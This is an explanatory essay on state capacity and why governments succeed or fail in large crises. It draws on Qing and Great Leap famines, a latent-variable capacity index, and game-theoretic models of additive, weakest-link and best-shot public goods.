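# State capacity and large crises: why societies solve some problems and fail at others

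## What state capacity is, and what it means for a problem to exceed it

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out what its rulers decide, whether or not the decision is wise. Political scientists, economists and historians use the concept mostly to explain long-run differences between countries, such as why some grew rich, kept the peace or built public services that work. It matters just as much in a crisis. Governments have stopped some epidemics and famines quickly and let others run their course, and neither wealth nor early warning fully explains the difference. People who argue about how governments will cope with advanced artificial intelligence cite the same record and draw opposite lessons from it.

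Scholars define state capacity in different ways. Rogers and Weller (2013), in *Income taxation and the validity of state capacity indicators*, define it as the ability to implement public policy, especially against resistance. Lindvall and Teorell (2016), in *State Capacity as Power*, define it as the strength of the causal link between the policies a government adopts and the outcomes it intends. They object to definitions that require a state to act cleanly or transparently, because those requirements concern how a state uses its power rather than how much it has. By their definition, a government that decides to expel a minority and does so within a month has shown a great deal of capacity. This is easy to forget in discussions of crises, where nearly everyone wants the state to succeed.

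### Deciding and carrying out

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is a ruling elite's ability to act without first bargaining with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. The Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked with any subject, but he had trouble reaching those who lived far from his court. The head of a modern democratic government cannot have a rival killed, but the tax office can assess and tax people's income at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850.

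The two powers vary independently, so Mann gets four types of state. A medieval European kingdom had little of either. Ancient empires such as Rome had despotic power but little reach. Capitalist democracies have reach without despotic power, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came close to both. Mann adds that the two dictatorships probably lost some reach by ruling despotically, and that neither mobilized its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He makes the claim about mobilization in a parenthesis and gives no figures for it.

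The modern concept of state capacity comes from the concept of infrastructural power. Despotic power belongs to the study of political regimes. Confusing the two causes particular trouble in a crisis, because an emergency decree increases only despotic power. It expands what rulers may order without, for example, putting a nurse in a village that had none.

### Taxes, territory and returned letters

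Reviewers of the literature on state capacity have counted at least seven components. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), Hanson and Sigman cut the list to three that any modern state needs to defend itself, keep order, maintain basic infrastructure and pay for these tasks.

Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue. The kind of tax a state collects is better evidence of it than the total. To tax anyone, as Rogers and Weller explain, officials must know who the economic actors are, work out what each one owes, and get the money. Customs duties make all of this easy, because goods pass through a few ports and border posts where an official can stand and wait. An income tax requires the same knowledge about people scattered over the whole country. When Rogers and Weller ranked countries by total tax as a share of the economy, Lesotho and Madagascar landed in the top quarter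 and the United States, Canada and Japan in the bottom quarter. Lesotho drew over 40 percent of its tax revenue from trade. Rogers and Weller prefer to use the share of tax revenue that comes from income taxes, which puts the three rich countries back near the top. (Their measure has a weakness of its own: a country that chooses to add a sales tax lowers its score without losing any ability.)

Coercive capacity is the ability to enforce order. According to the expert ratings in Our World in Data's *State Capacity*, the main authority in parts of West and East Africa and of Central and South America is an insurgent group, a criminal organization or another country. A national health ministry may be unable to work there even if it has vaccine, money and staff.

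Administrative capacity is the ability to run policy through competent officials. The economist Alberto Chong and his colleagues measured it by mailing ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and counting how many came back. About 60 percent did, after 228 days on average. Returning a letter costs little and offends no interest group, so the result depends largely on whether clerks do their jobs.

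### Estimating something that nobody can observe

Officials reveal capacity only when they use it, and a state does not always use all that it has, as Dincecco and Wang (2022), in *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*, point out. Hanson and Sigman therefore treat capacity as a hidden variable that leaves traces in many visible ones. They collected 21 indicators for the years 1960 to 2015, among them tax revenue, the frequency of censuses, military spending per head and expert ratings of the civil service. For each indicator they assume that

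x = c + λy + ε

where x is the value they observe for a country in a given year, y is the country's hidden capacity in that year, λ is the strength with which capacity shows up in this particular indicator, c is a constant and ε is error. The logic resembles judging the temperature of a room from 21 thermometers, each badly made in its own way: where the readings move together, the likeliest reason is the room. A statistical simulation works out which values of y are probable given all the indicators at once, and attaches a margin of uncertainty to each. Gaps in the data do less harm than one might fear, since half of the country-years have at least 12 indicators and nearly all have at least six.

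The resulting scale runs from −2.31 to 2.96. In 2015 Somalia, Yemen and the Central African Republic were near the bottom. Singapore was among the top 25, which is some evidence that the index does not simply measure democracy. The index tracks wealth closely (its correlation with the logarithm of income per head is 0.79), but even among countries of equal income, one more point of capacity was associated with a return rate about 21 percentage points higher for Chong's letters and a wait 69 days shorter.

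Hanson and Sigman also tried to estimate the three components separately by fitting models with two or three hidden variables instead of one. Only the single-variable model converged reliably. They conclude that the components are distinct as ideas but closely linked in practice. Tax collectors need records and the threat of enforcement, police and soldiers need pay, and a civil service needs both revenue and safe roads. This conclusion is plausible, and it matters for the study of crises because a researcher who claims to have isolated the effect of tax capacity, for example, may also have measured the effects of the other components.

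Still, a model's failure to find three dimensions in patchy data is weak evidence that only one exists. The problem may be the measures of coercion in particular. The number of police officers per head barely correlates with the index (0.03), and the number of soldiers correlates only slightly (0.26), perhaps because insecure rulers hire more of both. So coercive capacity enters the index largely through military budgets and expert ratings of law, order and territory, and experts may well base those ratings partly on how orderly the administration looks.

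The index also ends in 2015, even in the copy that the Quality of Government (QoG) Institute in Gothenburg downloaded in November 2025 and described in *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*. Anyone who applies it to the pandemic has to assume that state capacity changed little between 2015 and 2020. Another index, by Colin O'Reilly and Ryan Murphy, which QoG also distributes, runs from 1789 to 2021.

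### The circularity problem

A researcher who infers state capacity from outcomes cannot then use capacity to explain those outcomes. A commentator makes this mistake if she blames a town's flood on weak state capacity and then cites the flood as evidence that the state was weak. Lindvall and Teorell find this circular reasoning in a good deal of academic work.

It is hard to avoid measuring state capacity by the outcomes it is meant to explain. The index in Niskanen Center's *State Capacity and Liberal Democracy* scores security capacity by violent crime, property crime and war. That score may serve for a general ranking, but it can't explain why a country has little crime. Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter* takes a subtler approach and compares outcomes with national income. Estonian pupils are more than two years of schooling ahead of American pupils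 in mathematics, though Estonia's income per head is 40 percent lower. A capable state might be the reason, but so might Estonian parents.

Hanson and Sigman leave school enrollment, literacy and infant mortality out of their index, partly because a poor figure may only mean that a government had other priorities. This does not remove all the circularity, because expert ratings make up much of the index. Hanson and Sigman concede in *The State Capacity Dataset* that an expert who knows how fast an economy grew may let that influence her opinion of its bureaucracy.

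One remedy is to measure capacity long before the outcome. Hanson and Sigman tested how well each country's capacity in 1960, or the earliest year available, predicted conditions in 2010, holding constant initial income, the level of democracy and the tax take. An extra point on the index in 1960 was associated with about 12 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births and 5.3 more years of life expectancy in 2010. The index does well in this demanding test, but some of the 1960 ratings come from experts surveyed decades later, who knew how things had turned out.

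Another remedy is to count a state's resources. Lindvall and Teorell propose that revenue, trained staff and information matter most. Francisco Garfias, whose work Broadstreet's *State capacity* describes, used old census returns to count the officials in each Mexican municipality after the revolution. Such a count can mislead, since officials may be idle or corrupt, but the outcome of a later flood does not change it. Explaining why states succeed in crises requires, at a minimum, a measure that was taken beforehand, as pandemic preparedness indices were before COVID-19, or one that does not depend on how the crisis ended.

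### Three ways to fail

Capacity is only one of the things a government can lack. Suppose a town on a river floods badly one spring, and the aim was to keep the water out of the houses.

The river may have risen higher than any bank that engineers know how to build on that soil, in which case no government could have kept the houses dry. This is a failure of feasibility. Only new knowledge or a different aim would have helped. For example, moving the residents out for a week might have been feasible.

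In another case, a flood bank of ordinary height would have held, and the government wanted to build one. It approved the money, but it collected only half the tax, the ministry had two hydrologists for the entire country, and an armed group controlled the road to the quarry. A more capable state with the same river would have saved the town. This is the only one of the three cases in which the problem exceeded the state's capacity.

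In the remaining case the government had the money, the engineers and the road, and had built the same kind of bank for the capital. The town votes for the opposition, and the cabinet spent the money elsewhere. The government lacked political will, the readiness of those in power to use their capacity on a particular problem.

The three cases all end in the same flood, so telling them apart requires other evidence. If another country has kept out a comparable river, the task was feasible. If the same government has done something equally hard for another town, it probably had the capacity. Hanson and Sigman warn that measures of a state's effect on society tend to conflate a decision not to act with an inability to act. The American tax figures are an example, because a low total reflects a choice if the state could collect more.

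The boundaries also move over time. A government that chooses not to train hydrologists for twenty years is at first unwilling to prepare for floods, but eventually becomes unable to. Research can also make an infeasible task feasible, though expensive. Any judgment about what a state could have done therefore needs to specify a date, since a state that was unable to respond to a flood in the week before it hit may have been able to prepare for it in the preceding decade.

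### Public goods and the collective-action problem

Even if a town's residents want a flood bank, they may need a state to build it, because the bank is a public good, meaning that nobody can be shut out of its benefit and one person's use does not diminish it. The bank protects residents whether or not they paid for it.

Suppose the town has two districts, Upper Town and Lower Town. Each can pay 6 to build a stretch of bank, and each stretch protects both districts, which is worth 4 to each of them. The first number in each cell is what Upper Town ends up with, and the second is Lower Town's result.

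| | Lower Town pays | Lower Town does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Upper Town pays | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| Upper Town does not pay | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Lower Town pays, Upper Town gets 2 by paying too and 4 by leaving the work to its neighbor. If Lower Town does not pay, Upper Town loses 2 by paying alone and loses nothing by staying out. Either way it does better not to pay. Lower Town reasons identically, nobody builds, and both finish with 0 when they could have had 2. This is a collective-action problem: each party gains by leaving the work to others, so that all end up worse off. (The table assumes that every stretch of bank helps a little; the game changes where one success is enough, or where one gap ruins everything.)

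Lindvall and Teorell sort a state's instruments into coercion, economic incentives and propaganda, and each can change the payoffs in this table. A fine of more than 2 for not paying, or a reward of more than 2 for paying, makes payment the better choice whatever the neighbor does. Propaganda works if it leads residents to value doing their share.

A fine deters evasion only if the state has the capacity to enforce it. If the fine is 3 and officials catch every evader, both districts pay. If officials catch only half of them, the expected fine is 1.5, so evasion is again the better choice and the law has no effect. To make the law effective again, the government must catch more than two evaders in three or raise the penalty, and someone must still collect the higher penalty. Between countries there is usually no one to collect it, which is why states may fail together to solve a problem that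 each could solve at home.

People sometimes solve such problems without a state. Order is a public good, and Dincecco and Wang describe how stateless societies have kept it through threats of revenge, codes of honor and marriage between clans. But violence was still common. Dincecco and Wang cite Steven Pinker's estimate of more than 500 deaths a year per 100,000 people in societies without states, against about 10 homicides per 100,000 in the United States in the violent 1970s and 1980s. The comparison is rough because it sets an average over many societies against a single country, but the gap is very wide.

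### What counts as rising to a challenge

A society rises to a challenge when it reduces the harm, in time, compared with what would have happened otherwise. A town that stays dry in a year when the river never rose has not shown that it can handle a flood. A town that loses 40 people in a flood that would otherwise have killed 400 has done well, though newspapers will report a disaster. A good embankment finished the summer after a flood is still a failed response to that flood.

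The last condition is hard to check because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Lindvall and Teorell's definition has the same requirement, because they define a state's power over people as the extent to which people do what they would not have done without it. Historians and statisticians have to estimate what would have happened from similar places, earlier years or forecasts, and much of the disagreement about particular crises is about that estimate.

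There are five competing explanations for why some societies solve large crises and others fail. According to the first, societies succeed when the state is strong enough to raise money, keep order and run programs at the scale the crisis demands. According to the second, success depends on the structure of the problem, because a task that one party can finish alone is easier than one that every party must complete. The third explanation is political incentives. On this view, rulers act when inaction threatens their hold on power, and neglect harms for which nobody will blame them. The fourth is trust and local organization, because most crisis measures depend on people who comply without being policed and on neighbors who can act before the government arrives. The fifth and most pessimistic explanation is that every society reaches limits to what it can manage, after which further effort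 achieves less and less and some problems go unsolved whoever is in charge.

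## The view that a strong state decides the outcome

Fighting a famine takes grain, carts, silver, lists of the hungry and clerks to distribute relief. A government cannot assemble all of this after the rain has failed, and without it even a well-meaning ruler's orders will not keep people from starving. Those who emphasize state capacity therefore conclude that the revenue, staff and records a state has when a crisis begins largely determine how it ends.

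Dincecco and Wang argue from history that most governments of the past could not have raised more revenue, so better intentions would have changed little. Modern policy debates about whether a government is unable or merely unwilling to raise more presuppose a state that could. A capable state also helps before a crisis by protecting property, building roads and schooling children, which tend to make people richer and give the treasury more to draw on in a crisis. American war production in the 1940s is a natural example for this view because it depended on both a rich economy and a government able to direct it.

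### War, taxes and the decision to invest

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how such states arose. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) he argues that European rulers built administrations as a by-product of trying to beat their neighbors in war. Armies grew larger and more expensive, and a prince who wanted one had to tax, which required assessors, collectors and a treasury. Subjects resisted, and rulers often granted them rights and representation in return for compliance. When a war ended the debts remained, so the tax offices stayed open and could take on other work. Rulers who failed at this tended to lose their territory. Tilly counts some 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

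War did not have this effect everywhere. Dincecco and Wang describe rulers who had little reason to build a tax system because they could borrow abroad or live off raw-material exports. In early twentieth-century India, high-caste elites expected lower-caste voters to demand public services at the elites' expense, so they weakened the state's power to tax before that could happen. A theory of state capacity therefore also has to explain when people in power want more of it.

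The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson model that choice in *Pillars of Prosperity* (2011). Their basic model has two periods and two groups of equal size, one of which governs. A government cannot set a tax rate above its fiscal capacity. Extra capacity costs money now and can raise revenue only in the next period, so the governing group must estimate what a unit of future revenue will be worth to it.

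That depends on what the next government does with the money. In a year of common need, such as an invasion, any government spends it on defense, which benefits both groups. In an ordinary year the governing group may hand the money to its own members instead, but political institutions oblige it to give a share θ to the other group. A θ of 0 means that the winner takes everything, and a θ of ½ means equal shares. Let φ be the probability of a common need, α the value of a unit of revenue spent on it, and γ the probability that today's rulers will have lost power by then. To today's rulers, a unit of future revenue is worth on average

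V = φα + (1 − φ)[(1 − γ) × 2(1 − θ) + γ × 2θ]

The 2 is there because each group is half the population, so one unit of tax per head becomes two units per head if a single group receives all of it. Raising the unit costs taxpayers 1. Rulers therefore invest only if V exceeds 1 by enough to repay the cost of the new tax offices. Some invented numbers, with α set at 3, show how the conditions matter:

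| | φ | γ | θ | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, unstable, winner takes all | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same country under threat of war | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 |
| The same country with secure rulers | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.65 |
| The same country with equal shares | 0.1 | 0.75 | ½ | 1.2 |

In the top row, the rulers will probably lose power, and a better tax office would only enrich their rivals, so they leave the state weak. Danger, security in office and inclusive institutions each lead rulers to invest in the state instead. But the secure rulers in the third row invest mainly because they expect to keep the proceeds for their own group. Besley and Persson call this a redistributive state, as opposed to a common-interest state, and its capacity may not benefit the other half of the population.

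Besley and Persson report correlations across countries that fit the model, but they describe these correlations as preliminary. The model also implies that when a common need seems unlikely (φ is small), rulers may reasonably decline to build the capacity they would want if the need arose.

### Feeding Zhili in 1743 and 1744

The strongest historical case for this view comes from China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1912). The historian Pierre-Étienne Will reconstructed the relief of a drought in Zhili, the province around Beijing now called Hebei. As Mike Davis retells it in *Late Victorian Holocausts*, the spring rains failed two years in a row, the winter wheat died, and farmers collapsed in their fields from sunstroke. The province's own grain was nowhere near enough, yet there were no mass deaths from hunger or disease.

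The court learned of shortages quickly. From the 1690s it had developed a system of palace memorials, confidential reports that provincial officials sent directly to the emperor. In a review of Will's book republished by ChinaFile, the historian Jonathan Spence says that Will credits both the speed of these reports and the emperors' willingness to believe the people on the spot. It had always been difficult to decide whether a famine "really" existed, and in other periods officials let thousands die by insisting on full procedure before they decided.

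The grain was already in place because each county kept an "ever-normal" granary, which sold or lent grain in the hungry months of spring and restocked after the harvest. *Nourish the People* (Will and Wong 1991) estimates that the state originally collected 40 to 45 million shi for its granaries. (A shi is a measure of volume, and by Will's conversion a shi of white rice weighed about 84 kilograms.) The granaries were supposed to finance themselves, but spring sales seldom paid for the autumn purchases, and the government repeatedly made up the difference from taxes, contributions and grain meant for the capital. In a year of heavy distribution, the granaries could feed between 2 and 10 percent of a province's people for two months. They also held down market prices for everyone else.

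Fang Guancheng, the official who directed relief in Zhili, opened the county granaries at once. In the 1740s the state allowed each adult half a sheng of grain a day, or about 1,400 calories. Children from two to fifteen received half as much and infants nothing. The destitute could draw free grain for up to four months, while the moderately poor got a loan for one month. The relief of 1743–44 came to 1 million shi of grain (a shi is 100 sheng) and 0.87 million taels (Chinese ounces) of silver, according to a table that Davis compiled from Will and that the blog Maximum Red (2005) reprints.

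According to Spence, the Qing could feed two million people for eight months in some badly hit areas. He does not link the figure to a particular drought, but the supplies in Davis's table roughly match it. If a third of the recipients were children, two million people would have eaten about 2 million shi of grain in eight months. Officials in the 1740s counted a tael of silver as equal to a shi of grain. The match is loose because not everyone drew rations for the whole period. Officials in Shandong in 1736 also allowed twice the volume per person, perhaps because they issued unhusked grain, and at that rate the same supplies would have fed half as many people.

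*A Chinese Lesson for New Orleans (and elsewhere)* (Dunstan, 2007) draws on the working papers of an official who supervised flood relief in 1746 to show how much administration such a campaign took. Local officials made two surveys, one rating the damage to each field and the other sorting households by need. In three counties they found 834,390 people eligible. The planned cost was much more than twice the tax these counties owed each year, when the emperor had already excused the whole province from its main tax. But most recipients faced a gap between emergency food and winter rations, and the Board of Revenue in Beijing had repeatedly rejected the province's accounts because local officials had used their own discretion in giving out food.

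No one knows how many deaths the relief of 1743–44 prevented. The nearest comparison is the drought of 1876–79, which killed 2.5 million people in Zhili according to a contemporary estimate. The historian Lillian Li thinks that number may be too high, and the later drought covered far more territory, which made grain harder to bring in. Still, if relief in the 1740s prevented even a tenth as many deaths, it saved a quarter of a million people.

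### Why later Qing governments could not repeat it

The drought of the 1870s killed between 9.5 and 13 million of the roughly 108 million people in five northern provinces. *North China famine, 1876-79* describes how the state had by then lost much of its money and stored grain. In the eighteenth century the treasury normally held 20 million taels or more, but suppressing a single rebellion between 1796 and 1804 cost about 100 million. The much larger rebellions after 1850 cut Beijing off from the revenue of thirteen provinces, and by some calculations military spending took nearly three-quarters of the budget. Soldiers and officials also ran down the granaries. Local elites replaced these with makeshift stores, but could not move grain between regions.

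Money alone does not explain the difference. Relief offices in Shanxi, the province with the worst famine, distributed 10.7 million taels of silver, about twelve times as much as the Zhili campaign had used, but the same 1 million shi of grain. Silver is of limited use where there is little grain to buy. Fuller's *Changing disaster relief regimes in modern China viewed through four famines, 1870s-1950s* describes dried-up canals, carts stuck in the mountain passes, and grain prices that tripled in places. Zhili had been easier to supply, so geography explains part of the contrast.

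The order of events is hard to explain by state capacity alone, because an earlier change in policy helped to produce the incapacity of the 1870s. Will and Wong find that the granaries began to decline when officials changed their minds about the system's usefulness, and that shortages of money and staff then reinforced the decline. Some officials had argued that state grain sales discouraged merchants from bringing in supplies, and that the government should store silver and rely on the market to supply grain. By the end of the eighteenth century, fewer than 30 percent of government granaries had any grain in stock.

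### The Great Leap famine

China's history of famine is evidence against the view that state capacity decides outcomes. The communist state that took over in 1949 had party members in the villages, where the Qing had relied on a single magistrate for an entire county, yet it presided over the deadliest famine in modern history. Fuller puts the toll of 1958–62 at 36 to 45 million, while *North China famine, 1876-79* puts it at about 30 million.

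The state's reach helped cause the famine. In 1958, the first year of the Great Leap Forward, the Chinese government moved farmers into communes and demanded enormous harvests. Local leaders exaggerated what they had grown, and the official figure for that year's grain was 375 million tons, which the government later cut to 200 million. Collectors took grain from the villages as if the reports were true. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who shared his doubts, which made honest reporting dangerous just as people were beginning to starve.

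The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared tested this explanation in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015). They found that rural areas kept enough food to avoid a severe famine if it had been shared evenly, and that death rates during the famine were higher in places that produced more food per head. A simple harvest failure would have led to higher death rates where less food was produced. The actual pattern makes sense if the state set quotas in advance, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when crops fell short. A weaker state would have had more trouble taking the grain from villages.

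James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) offers a general account of such disasters. To govern a society from a distance, officials reduce it to maps, registers and standard units, and they come to treat whatever these omit as unimportant, such as a farmer's knowledge of when to plant a particular field. Every modern state simplifies in this way. Scott argues that catastrophe also requires an official faith in redesigning society by scientific plan, an authoritarian government willing to impose the plan, and a population too weak to resist. His longest examples are Soviet collectivization and the forced villages of Tanzania, but his account also fits the Great Leap well.

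Defenders of the capacity view can answer that a government which doesn't know how much grain it has is not a strong state. This is reasonable, and the palace memorials suggest that accurate information was much of what made the Qing effective. But the reply relies on hindsight. In 1958, China had a recent census, a national statistics bureau and household registers, so a researcher would have rated its capacity to gather information fairly highly, yet its officials had no reason to pass on bad news. An eighteenth-century magistrate who reported a failed harvest could hope for grain and lower taxes, whereas a commune leader who did so in 1959 risked denunciation. Amartya Sen stresses elections and a free press as protections against famine, but neither regime had them, so something else must explain the difference.

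### Unable or unwilling?

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Econlib in April 2020 that the whole literature on state capacity mistakes bad priorities for weakness. Western governments had just closed much of their economies within weeks and spent trillions, so he saw no grounds for calling them incapable. Yet the $2.2 trillion American relief act of that spring devoted almost nothing to testing. Caplan says we can tell inability from unwillingness by watching what happens when a government makes a task its absolute priority.

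One of his readers answered that closing an economy is easy, because the government asks and most people comply, whereas a railway tunnel under the Hudson requires real project management. This is a good reply, because a state that can transfer money can't necessarily run laboratories, even if such capacities tend to go together across countries. Other readers wanted state capacity to include the ability to choose sensible policies. That would protect the theory from counterexamples but make it empty, since any bad decision would then count as a lack of capacity.

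Caplan's test can be applied, roughly, to the Qing. In the worst years of the 1870s famine, the court was paying for a distant and expensive campaign to recover Xinjiang from rebels and Russia, and it retook most of the territory. So the state could still do something difficult when it cared enough. Some officials had wanted famine relief to come first, others preferred coastal defense, and a weak court wavered between them. But an army of tens of thousands needed far less food than the millions who were hungry, and the granaries would have been empty even if the court had put relief first. Better priorities would probably have saved many people in 1877, but relief like that of 1744 would have required different priorities decades earlier.

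### Wealth and survival

Rich societies usually have strong states, but Vincent Geloso and Alexander Salter argue in *State Capacity and Economic Development* (2020) that this might be true even if strong states did nothing to make anyone rich. A wealthy society that cannot defend itself is an attractive target. If stronger neighbors absorb such societies, historians will later find few rich countries with weak states. Wealth also pays for state capacity. Tilly's shrinking list of European states looks like evidence that capacity matters, but by this argument it is also a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from the states that survived.

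This objection is strongest against comparisons between whole countries. It is weaker against studies within one country, such as those that Dincecco and Wang cite on post offices in nineteenth-century American counties and royal officials in colonial Colombia, because the disappearance of conquered states cannot explain local differences. Reverse causation is still possible in these studies, since a government may open post offices where business is already good. Dincecco and Wang think that enough studies have now dealt with this problem to establish that capacity affects development. Even if they are right, that would not show that capacity improves crisis response. The Qing case cannot separate the effect of administration from that of money, because the state of the 1740s had both better administration and a fuller treasury than its successor.

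### Whether capacity is necessary, sufficient or an amplifier

Famine relief did not depend on a strong central state in 1920–21, when drought struck the same five northern provinces as in the 1870s. Warlords had divided the country, yet Fuller estimates that 500,000 people died, around a twentieth of the earlier toll. He gives much of the credit to customary relief by villages, county officials and charities, which worked alongside national and foreign organizations. Railways, which had not yet been built in the 1870s, must also have helped. But when drought returned in 1928–30, civil war and a change in the state's priorities contributed to the collapse of relief, and about 10 million people died. Groups other than the central government could collect grain and move it safely, but a government at war could prevent them from doing so.

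State capacity is not sufficient either. The Great Leap Forward shows this, and many powerful states in the Seshat databank of past societies ended their crises in civil war or collapse. Capacity is better understood as an amplifier of rulers' decisions, including harmful ones. A state that has the expertise to maintain a river's dikes can also use it to breach them. *From “Nourish the People” to “Sacrifice for the Nation”* (2014), by Kathryn Edgerton-Tarpley, compares the famine of the 1870s with the Yellow River flood of 1938–47, which the Nationalist government caused by breaching a dike to slow the Japanese army.

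If this is right, strong states should have a wider range of results than weak ones, including some of the best and some of the worst. Data on today's countries can easily hide the bad end of that range. Dolan (2024), in *Good data on good government*, compared 153 countries and found that high capacity usually occurs with liberal democracy, with exceptions including Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Courts and voters therefore also restrain most capable states, so when a study finds that these states handle crises better, some of the effect may come from those restraints rather than from capacity.

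## The view that the structure of the problem decides

Even if capacity amplifies what rulers decide, the outcome also depends on which countries' capacity a problem requires. Any country with good enough laboratories can invent a vaccine that everybody else then uses, but eradicating the disease requires success in every country, including those whose governments do not control their own territory. On the structural view, such differences between problems explain more about how crises end than the strength of any particular state does. A government can succeed at one task and fail at another in the same year without becoming weaker or less willing.

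### Maximum, minimum and sum

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is simply the sum of what everyone contributes. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that efforts can combine in other ways. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the separate contributions and X the amount of the good that everyone ends up with. Then

additive problem: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

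weakest-link problem: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

best-shot problem: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Hirshleifer illustrated the minimum with a round island on which each landowner builds the dike along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the lowest dike determines how well the whole island is protected. He illustrated the maximum with several batteries firing at a single incoming missile, where one hit saves the city. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, sorted global public goods in the same way, into "single best efforts", "weakest links" and "aggregate efforts".

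How efforts combine changes what each party wants to do. In the earlier example, Upper Town and Lower Town could each pay 6 for a stretch of flood bank, and each stretch was worth 4 to each district. Suppose full protection is still worth 8 to each district. In a weakest-link version, one gap lets the whole river in, so a single stretch is worth nothing. In a best-shot version, either district's bank protects both. The table shows Upper Town's result.

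| | Both pay | Only Upper Town pays | Only Lower Town pays | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Weakest-link | 2 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-shot | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The additive game is the original collective-action problem, so neither district pays. In the weakest-link game, Upper Town gains nothing by free riding, because leaving a gap would flood its own houses. It pays if it trusts Lower Town to pay, but loses 6 if Lower Town doesn't. In the best-shot game, Upper Town would rather build alone than be flooded, but would much rather Lower Town built, so the danger is that each waits for the other.

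Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions on players who moved one after another. As predicted, players free rode least often in the weakest-link game and most often in the best-shot game. Free riding in a best-shot problem does less harm than its frequency may suggest, because a second flood bank would waste money.

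### The odds, and what each kind of problem demands

Suppose that eradicating a disease requires 190 states to each stop it at home, and that each has a 99 percent chance of succeeding. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15 percent. To raise it to 90 percent, each state would have to fail no more than about once in 1,800 attempts. Now suppose that five laboratories are looking for a vaccine, each with an independent 30 percent chance of finding one. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. Eradication is much less likely than a vaccine in this example, even though each state is far more reliable than each laboratory, because eradication requires every state to succeed and a vaccine requires only one laboratory to.

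Real attempts are seldom independent. If the same shocks tend to hit many states at once, their failures overlap and the chance that all 190 succeed is better than 15 percent. For the laboratories, overlap lowers the chance that any succeeds, since five teams pursuing the same idea may be little better than one. An eradication campaign can also try again next year wherever it failed. These figures are therefore poor forecasts for any actual campaign, but they show why a single failure matters so much more in a weakest-link problem.

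A best-shot problem needs only one party that is able and willing to solve it. Deflecting an asteroid is a standard example. A rich country may pay for all of the work because its own benefit exceeds the cost. Enforcement hardly matters, since nobody else has to do anything. The sponsor's main decision is how to spread the money, and funding five different approaches with a 30 percent chance each is better than funding a single one with a 60 percent chance. Things can still go wrong if several capable countries wait for one another, or if whoever succeeds keeps the invention to themselves.

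In a weakest-link problem, money should go to whoever is most likely to fail. Suppose that 189 states each have a 99.99 percent chance of success and one government in a civil war has a 50 percent chance. The chance that all of them succeed is about 49 percent. Perfecting the 189 would add only one percentage point, whereas raising the weak state's chance to 90 percent would bring the overall chance to 88 percent. Threats are of little use against a government that is unable rather than unwilling to act, so leaders have to finance its work instead. They also have to inspect, because states keep up their own efforts only while they believe that the others are doing so. A state that knows it is the last holdout can also demand a lot in return for cooperating, since its refusal would waste everybody else's work.

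Solving an additive problem depends most on enforcement. If 190 equal states share the work and one drops out, the result falls by about half a percent, which even that state may not notice. Every state can reason this way, so someone has to measure what each party does and penalize shirking, which is hardest between countries. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is an additive problem, although a few large emitters matter far more than the rest.

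This qualifies the capacity view, because the strongest state's capacity matters most in a best-shot problem and the weakest state's matters most in a weakest-link problem. Average capacity could therefore rise around the world while eradication became harder because one government collapsed. A single disease can also pose all three types of problem in turn: inventing the vaccine is best-shot, producing enough doses is additive, and reaching the last infected village is weakest-link. Most real cases fall between the pure types. Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot problems as the extremes of "weaker-link" and "better-shot" problems, in which the smallest or largest effort counts most but the others count too.

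### Thresholds

In an additive problem, one person's contribution normally makes little difference, but it can be decisive if the problem has a threshold, a level of danger or effort at which the outcome changes abruptly. If a town needs exactly 1,000 sandbags to keep the river out and has laid 999, whoever holds the last bag has a strong reason to lay it.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known experiment on whether people take advantage of this. The researchers put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. The target was €120 per group, or €20 a head. If a group reached it, the researchers spent the money on a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the students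 kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, the students lost everything they had left with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version.

A player who gives €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps €40 with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of loss, or €40(1 − p) on average.

| Risk of loss | Gives €20, target reached | Gives €20, target missed | Gives nothing, target missed | Groups that reached the target |
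|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €2 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €10 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €18 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 percent risk, groups did better on average by contributing nothing than by meeting the target, although those that failed still lost whatever they had paid in before giving up. At 50 percent, success was worth no more on average than doing nothing. The results in the two lower rows are therefore weak evidence about whether people can cooperate. Surprisingly, half the groups still narrowly missed the target at 90 percent, where success was worth five times as much as inaction. Players could not talk to one another, and each could hope that the others would cover the gap, because a player who gave nothing kept the full €40 if the group succeeded.

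### When nobody knows where the threshold is

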